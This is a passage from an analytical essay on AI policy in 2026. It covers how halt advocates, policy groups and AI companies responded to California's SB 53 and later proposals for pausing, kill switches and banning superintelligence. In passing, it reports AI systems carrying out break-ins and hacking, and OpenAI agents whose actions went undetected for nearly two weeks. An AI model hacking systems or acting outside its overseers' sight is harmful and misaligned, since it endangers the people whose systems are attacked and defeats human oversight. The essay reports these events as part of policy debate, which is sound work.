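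OpenAI's position had changed considerably since 2025, when it asked California to treat companies with certain European or federal commitments as already compliant with SB 53. Its proposals had also improved since the summer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework OpenAI put forward in June and found that the company had specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than how to measure a model, define a threshold or choose an assessor. The November proposal at least included a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

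Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because this could make a model more capable without improving its score.

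Kaplan's objections are serious, but SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds, and a shared limit would fix that weakness. A limit that several companies agreed on would be harder for any one of them to reinterpret after building a model.

### Can a company ask for rules and keep racing?

Many critics doubted that these requests meant much while the companies carried on as before. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* pointed out that the June call to be ready to slow down came from one of the fastest-moving companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build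 it first. On this view, a company that promises to pause if everyone else does need not change anything until an agreement exists, and meanwhile it adds to the danger it describes.

Amodei answered with a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that a safer practice is possible and others copy it to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and wrote that those companies almost always take more interest after a few people do so. He admitted that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field, but he thought Anthropic's record justified the strategy overall.

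His evidence for that is weak, because nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without Anthropic. The embedded evaluators are a better example. Anthropic committed to them in September, and a White House accord on superintelligence later advocated similar steps for the whole industry, though Anthropic's commitment may not have been the reason.

Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work in line with its position. Lotz reported that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also adopted a trial 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, less than a quarter of even the shorter wait Amodei wanted the law to require. He would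 presumably say that a company can't go much further alone without losing its lead, but critics expect little from voluntary restraint for the same reason.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the November plan from the other direction, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has shaped to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise described an unfavorable response to the proposals outside Anthropic.

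Sacks's suspicion is partly reasonable, since a company that already pays for evaluators and lawyers can more easily afford compulsory testing. But limiting the speed of frontier development would be a strange way for a company to shut out rivals, because it holds back the leaders and gives others time to catch up. The October draft fits his suspicion better. It would have replaced some state rules with a federal power that the government could seldom use, which suited Anthropic because the rules were weak rather than strict. A rule can still reduce the risk even if it benefits the company that proposed it.

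### Policy groups and commentators

The policy groups mostly asked for more while still supporting disclosure. Calvin attacked Anthropic's compliance framework and draft bill because the company promised so little in them, but that doesn't show that Encode regretted SB 53. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project wanted outside evaluation of the risks as the next step, but he also helped Illinois build on the same kind of safety framework.

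Carnegie's researchers also kept working on SB 53. In February, two of them warned that the transparency laws might turn out to be merely symbolic. In November, both contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), which discussed how California should implement its law and argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance around the world. *Trust but Verify* treated the doubts about SB 53 as a reason to implement it well.

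Hardly anyone prominent seems to have argued in late 2026 that disclosure was enough. People who opposed stronger rules were more likely to dispute the danger. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejected the premise of Anthropic's June statement, citing the group's own research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful, autonomous AI. In January, Frazier wanted regulators to intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", under laws that gather data and expire unless legislators renew them. He wrote that before Mythos, so it doesn't show whether he would count its hacking abilities as a proven risk.

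The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the plainest account of a change of mind. California legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December, and Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed two of them the next day in *RTFB*. He wrote that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". If AB 1 passes, California will have strengthened its own law, which would be better evidence against crowding out than the Illinois act.

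The other bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in AI research. It could eventually limit AI capabilities themselves. Mowshowitz said he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He still saw that risk but now thought that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that rejecting the bill was riskier.

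## Did halt advocates change their position?

Halt advocates wanted much the same things in December 2026 as they had before the transparency laws passed. Several became more hopeful about politics during 2026, but they credited voters, accidents and a few sympathetic politicians, and hardly any of them cited the 2025 laws.

### MIRI's scenarios a year later

MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for a general audience, mentions neither law, though both had already passed. MIRI still placed the world in the Light-Touch scenario, where governments leave most decisions to the companies, and wrote that this path "does nothing to address the loss of control risks" that current ways of building AI will probably create.

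| | Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | MIRI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the world stands | Roughly in Light-Touch | Still in something like Light-Touch |
| Loss of control under Light-Touch | High risk | Light-Touch "does nothing" about it |
| Ways Light-Touch could end well | Three, all of which need alignment to be fairly easy | None listed |
| Transparency rules | Possible preparation for an off switch, raised as a research question | Something governments may add as AI becomes more important |
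| Risk of bad lock-in with an off switch and halt | Mid | Relatively low if countries build the off switch together |
| Preferred course | Build an off switch, then halt | Halt, or start with the off switch if a halt isn't yet feasible |

Most of these differences probably come from shortening a long paper. Only the judgement about lock-in seems to have changed, in favour of a halt. The summary is therefore weak evidence that MIRI reconsidered its view after the laws passed, or that it considered the laws and dismissed them. MIRI did give some thought to the present, though, since it dated its description of current affairs to April 2026.

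MIRI had good reason to keep the Light-Touch label, because that scenario already allows for laws like SB 53 that help governments see what AI companies are doing.

"Does nothing" is harder to defend if MIRI meant it to cover the laws. SB 53 counts loss of control as a catastrophic risk and requires large developers to describe how they guard against it. MIRI could answer that describing a danger doesn't reduce it if nobody knows how to control the system. That answer is strong for superintelligence but weaker for the models of 2026, since some of their break-ins began with a badly configured test, which ordinary care can prevent.

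The fallback is the part of MIRI's programme closest to incrementalism. MIRI argued that governments could start building an off switch before they agree that a halt is necessary, because it seems uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. It also expected the idea to appeal to people who worry more about terrorism or international instability than about extinction. The 2025 scenario already put the off switch before the halt, so the fallback was not a concession to events in 2026.

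MIRI and the incrementalists both want governments to build capacity now, but they want different capacities. MIRI wants governments to be able to enforce a halt by tracking and restricting advanced chips, limiting the publication of algorithms that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steering key researchers towards safer work. A developer can comply fully with SB 53 without helping any government do these things.

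### Where MIRI looked for hope

MIRI spent much of 2026 talking to the public. Its early-summer newsletter reported an op-ed in The Hill asking the US government to lead a global halt, and a series of debates and interviews. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, went on Fox News to connect Mythos to the wider dangers of advanced AI. MIRI had also started AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on subjects including jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would become more open to its warnings about the long term.

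The newsletter reported several hopeful signs. Senator Bernie Sanders had held a forum in April on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. A MIRI staff member had written a memo about promising signals from China. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to pause frontier development, and MIRI thought this made it "an excellent time" for readers to ask their representatives to support an international halt.

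MIRI included no state law among these signs, although the Illinois legislature had recently passed its bill requiring audits. StopWatch may have covered the bill, so the omission shows only that MIRI didn't choose it as news for its supporters. The choice is consistent with MIRI's strategy, which depends on politicians understanding the danger and on countries agreeing to stop, because a state audit law does little to advance either.

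### ControlAI's bans and smaller measures

ControlAI drafted a British bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. It is a private member's bill, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law, but this one still gives MPs something specific to support.

ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, thinks the main obstacle is that too few people know about the risk, and that each lawmaker who supports the campaign makes the next one easier to persuade. ControlAI started in Britain with no supporters. When it began work in Canada, Germany and the United States, it could tell lawmakers there that dozens of their British counterparts already saw superintelligence as a national security threat. Miotti counted more than 130 supporting lawmakers in 2026.

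This is a hopeful view of legislatures, but the transparency laws did not cause it, and ControlAI was already working this way in 2025. The count is also a generous measure of progress, because a lawmaker can endorse a campaign at little risk and may still vote against a ban when companies and party leaders object.

ControlAI also supported a bipartisan "kill switch" bill in the US House that fell well short of a ban. According to the Office of Representative Lieu, the bill would let regulators respond to a dangerous model in stages, by limiting its capabilities, restricting access, suspending it or ordering a complete shutdown. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep the model's weights and other records for investigators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an incrementalist group, supported the bill too.

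So ControlAI doesn't object to partial laws as such, or to incident reports. A regulator that received a report under this bill could shut the model down, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services can do very little with one.

### Three readings of one Anthropic post

In June, halt organisations disagreed about what Anthropic meant by "the option to slow or temporarily pause". ControlAI argued in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that the wording was deliberately vague and committed the company to nothing. It said that Anthropic and OpenAI express concern to people who fear AI and enthusiasm to investors, then carry on as before. When CNN asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down, he began by saying that Anthropic would keep building its technology.

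The California working group had used the history of tobacco to argue that governments should make companies disclose what they know. ControlAI concluded from the same history that a skilled lobbyist looks worried and promises to continue "responsibly" instead of denying the harm. It warned readers not to count vague statements as wins.

ControlAI cited state legislation as another example of companies adjusting their positions to suit different audiences. It pointed out that OpenAI spent 2025 trying to override state AI rules, then backed Illinois legislation after Mythos made Washington more interested in oversight. One of the Illinois bills would largely have shielded OpenAI from liability. ControlAI objected that none of these changes in position committed OpenAI to act differently.

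This criticism is fair of a press statement but not of a law, because the act Illinois passed will require yearly audits of OpenAI from 2028, whatever the company's reasons for supporting it. ControlAI did not say whether it thought the act was worth having.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) read Anthropic's post far more warmly, as an echo of the institute's own 2023 call for a pause. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that companies' recognition of the need to slow down or pause some kinds of development "should give everyone hope", and offered to work with anyone who agreed. MIRI treated the post as a chance to lobby. Since three halt organisations read the same blog post so differently, there is little reason to expect halt advocates to share a single view of a long statute.

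ControlAI predicted that Amodei would speak less against people who wanted a pause, but that the companies would change little about what they did. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed a training run by at least six weeks. This went further than ControlAI had predicted. But Anthropic was still building more powerful models, and ControlAI could reasonably call six weeks a small change.

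### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The sponsors had not yet released the full text, and Axios considered the bill's level of support unclear.

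*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, described a cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, or a "corporate death penalty" if they were companies. The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere. The proposal came closer than any other American proposal that year to what MIRI and ControlAI want.

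Taken literally, the definition of superintelligence might extend the permanent ban to models that companies already sell, although the full text could be narrower. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the definition covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something well beyond human ability. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president said the model might already count as artificial general intelligence.

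Casar said that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Eleven months earlier, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute had welcomed SB 53 as giving AI the same safeguards as sandwich shops. Casar was talking about the whole country, which had no federal law like SB 53. But his comparison works fairly well in California too, because SB 53 doesn't let any official take a dangerous model off the market the way a health inspector can close a food truck.

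Published safety commitments did help the sponsors make their case. They quoted 2025 statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would stop development if they could not continue safely, along with a similar promise Anthropic made in 2023, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. An incrementalist could fairly argue that disclosure worked here, because it gave politicians promises to compare with the companies' conduct. But all three companies made these promises before SB 53 took effect.

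The sponsors based the rest of their case on accidents. They cited break-ins by AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and noted that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what more than a thousand of its agents had done in July.

### The Future of Life Institute credits the voters

The Future of Life Institute had been the most hopeful halt organisation in 2025, and it kept working through ordinary politics. In March 2026, according to its *Media room*, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions. The institute later announced in a newsletter headline that Illinois had passed "America's strongest AI safety bill", which suggests it still valued state laws that fall far short of a ban.

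The Future of Life Institute's appeals became more urgent in September. It welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but wanted practical solutions. Four days later, its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

After the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) declared in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning", because voters in both Republican and Democratic states had chosen candidates who promised to regulate AI. He did not mention the state laws he had welcomed a year earlier. He was more confident than before, but his reason was still public support for regulation. In 2025 he had cited polls showing that voters wanted rules, and now he cited an election, which is better evidence because candidates had won or lost.

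This evidence isn't conclusive, though. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that it was unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption or the cost of living. A political committee that backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres won all six races in which it spent money, but that is a small number, and the committee could have chosen races its candidates were likely to win anyway.

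### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety and other signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it raced to build self-improving AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the offering raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week.

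Nate Soares of MIRI and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, both signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Signing is therefore evidence that someone distrusts Anthropic, but not necessarily that they support a halt.

The signatories also accused Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation" but did not say which regulation. They might have meant SB 53, but they more likely meant Anthropic's leaked federal bill, because the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, had defended SB 53's purpose in 2025.

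The signatories also accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The best-known example is the promise it dropped in February 2026, but it did that openly. They may have had other changes in mind, or meant that few people noticed.

The statement hardened the Center for AI Safety's public attitude toward a company more than toward any law. The center's newsletter had described a dispute among people worried about AI over whether to persuade developers to stop or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. People on either side of that dispute could still think SB 53 was a good start.

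### Who drew a lesson from the 2025 laws?

The clearest judgement on the laws' limits came from their lead sponsors in California, New York and Illinois, who issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) on 3 September, the day of the Sanders–Casar announcement. They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace frontier AI were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They asked the leading companies to immediately negotiate a common pacing framework that outside parties could verify.

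Bores and colleagues still wanted action by states, Congress and other countries, and did not say that their laws had failed. They turned to the companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. A halt advocate could quote this as an admission that ordinary legislation is too slow. But their proposal depends on companies agreeing to slow down, and ControlAI had said in June that companies would not do this.

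Felix Moses, who does not appear to be a halt advocate, reviewed California's AI rules in a November forum post, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), and concluded that "so far it's just SB 53". Two newer acts deal with AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Moses still expected California to pass some form of emergency shutdown law, even without further campaigning. In September, Newsom had ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory verification, kill switches and auditors based inside companies.

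Moses was more worried about time. California bills usually take effect the following January, so legislators who want results within 6 to 12 months need something faster, such as an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, is the best example of a halt sympathiser changing his mind about state law. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he argued that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying is very low. When he endorsed SB 27, the California bill to slow AI development, he said that such a bill would have been far outside what politicians would consider a year earlier, and that waiting for Congress was no longer a credible alternative.

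He had come to think that having no law was more dangerous than having a clumsy one, though he did not necessarily trust legislators more. He changed his mind more because of how fast AI was advancing than because of anything SB 53 had done.

California lawmakers announced an even stronger proposal in the same week, which included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Halt advocates now had a proposal for a partial halt in a state legislature, though it had not become law.

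### More hope about legislatures, less about time

Halt advocates' views changed unevenly across three beliefs that people often conflate. They had never thought disclosure was enough, and nothing in 2026 gave them reason to change their minds. The Future of Life Institute clearly became more confident that legislatures can act against catastrophic risk, and ControlAI had new bills to support. MIRI saw more sympathy among politicians but still called for an international halt.

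Whether strong rules will come in time is a separate matter, and here the news was mixed. Politicians were moving faster, but so was AI. Some invented numbers show how a person could change their mind about legislatures and still be equally worried. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave binding national controls a 20% chance of passing by 2028, and thought that if they passed, they had a 70% chance of coming before a dangerous system. That makes a 14% chance of controls in time:

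0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

By the end of 2026 the same person thinks controls are 50% likely to pass. But AI has advanced so quickly that they now see only a 28% chance of the controls coming early enough:

0.50 × 0.28 = 0.14

This person has updated a great deal on politics, and anyone who looked only at their overall pessimism would miss it.

### Is the halt position untestable?

A critic can object that no partial law could count against MIRI's view, because MIRI predicted weak laws and considers anything short of a worldwide halt inadequate. MIRI's April summary seems to illustrate the problem, since its conclusions were the same after two new laws had passed.

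Halt advocates can reply that the laws have no bearing on their main claim. MIRI's central argument is the technical claim that nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, and that building it would therefore probably end in catastrophe. SB 53 was about as likely to pass whether MIRI is right or wrong about alignment, so MIRI had no reason to revise that claim when Newsom signed the act. Research on alignment could still prove it wrong.

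Halt advocates are right that the passage of SB 53 wasn't evidence against their claim that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but by the same reasoning they can't cite the law's weaknesses as evidence for it. California's narrow incident-reporting rules show only that legislators gave way to pressure, and perhaps that lightly regulated companies need closer supervision. MIRI avoided the mistake of treating such weaknesses as technical evidence in its April summary, which made its case without using the laws.

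The reply doesn't apply to MIRI's political claims, such as its claim that only lawmakers who understand the danger of extinction will pass strong enough laws. Many of the lawmakers who wanted kill switches and powers to block models in 2026 were reacting to hacking, so their bills could test that claim if they pass. But MIRI still had not defined what would make a law strong enough. Its April summary recommended "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for an off switch, but didn't describe the minimum that a single country could pass as a real first step toward one.
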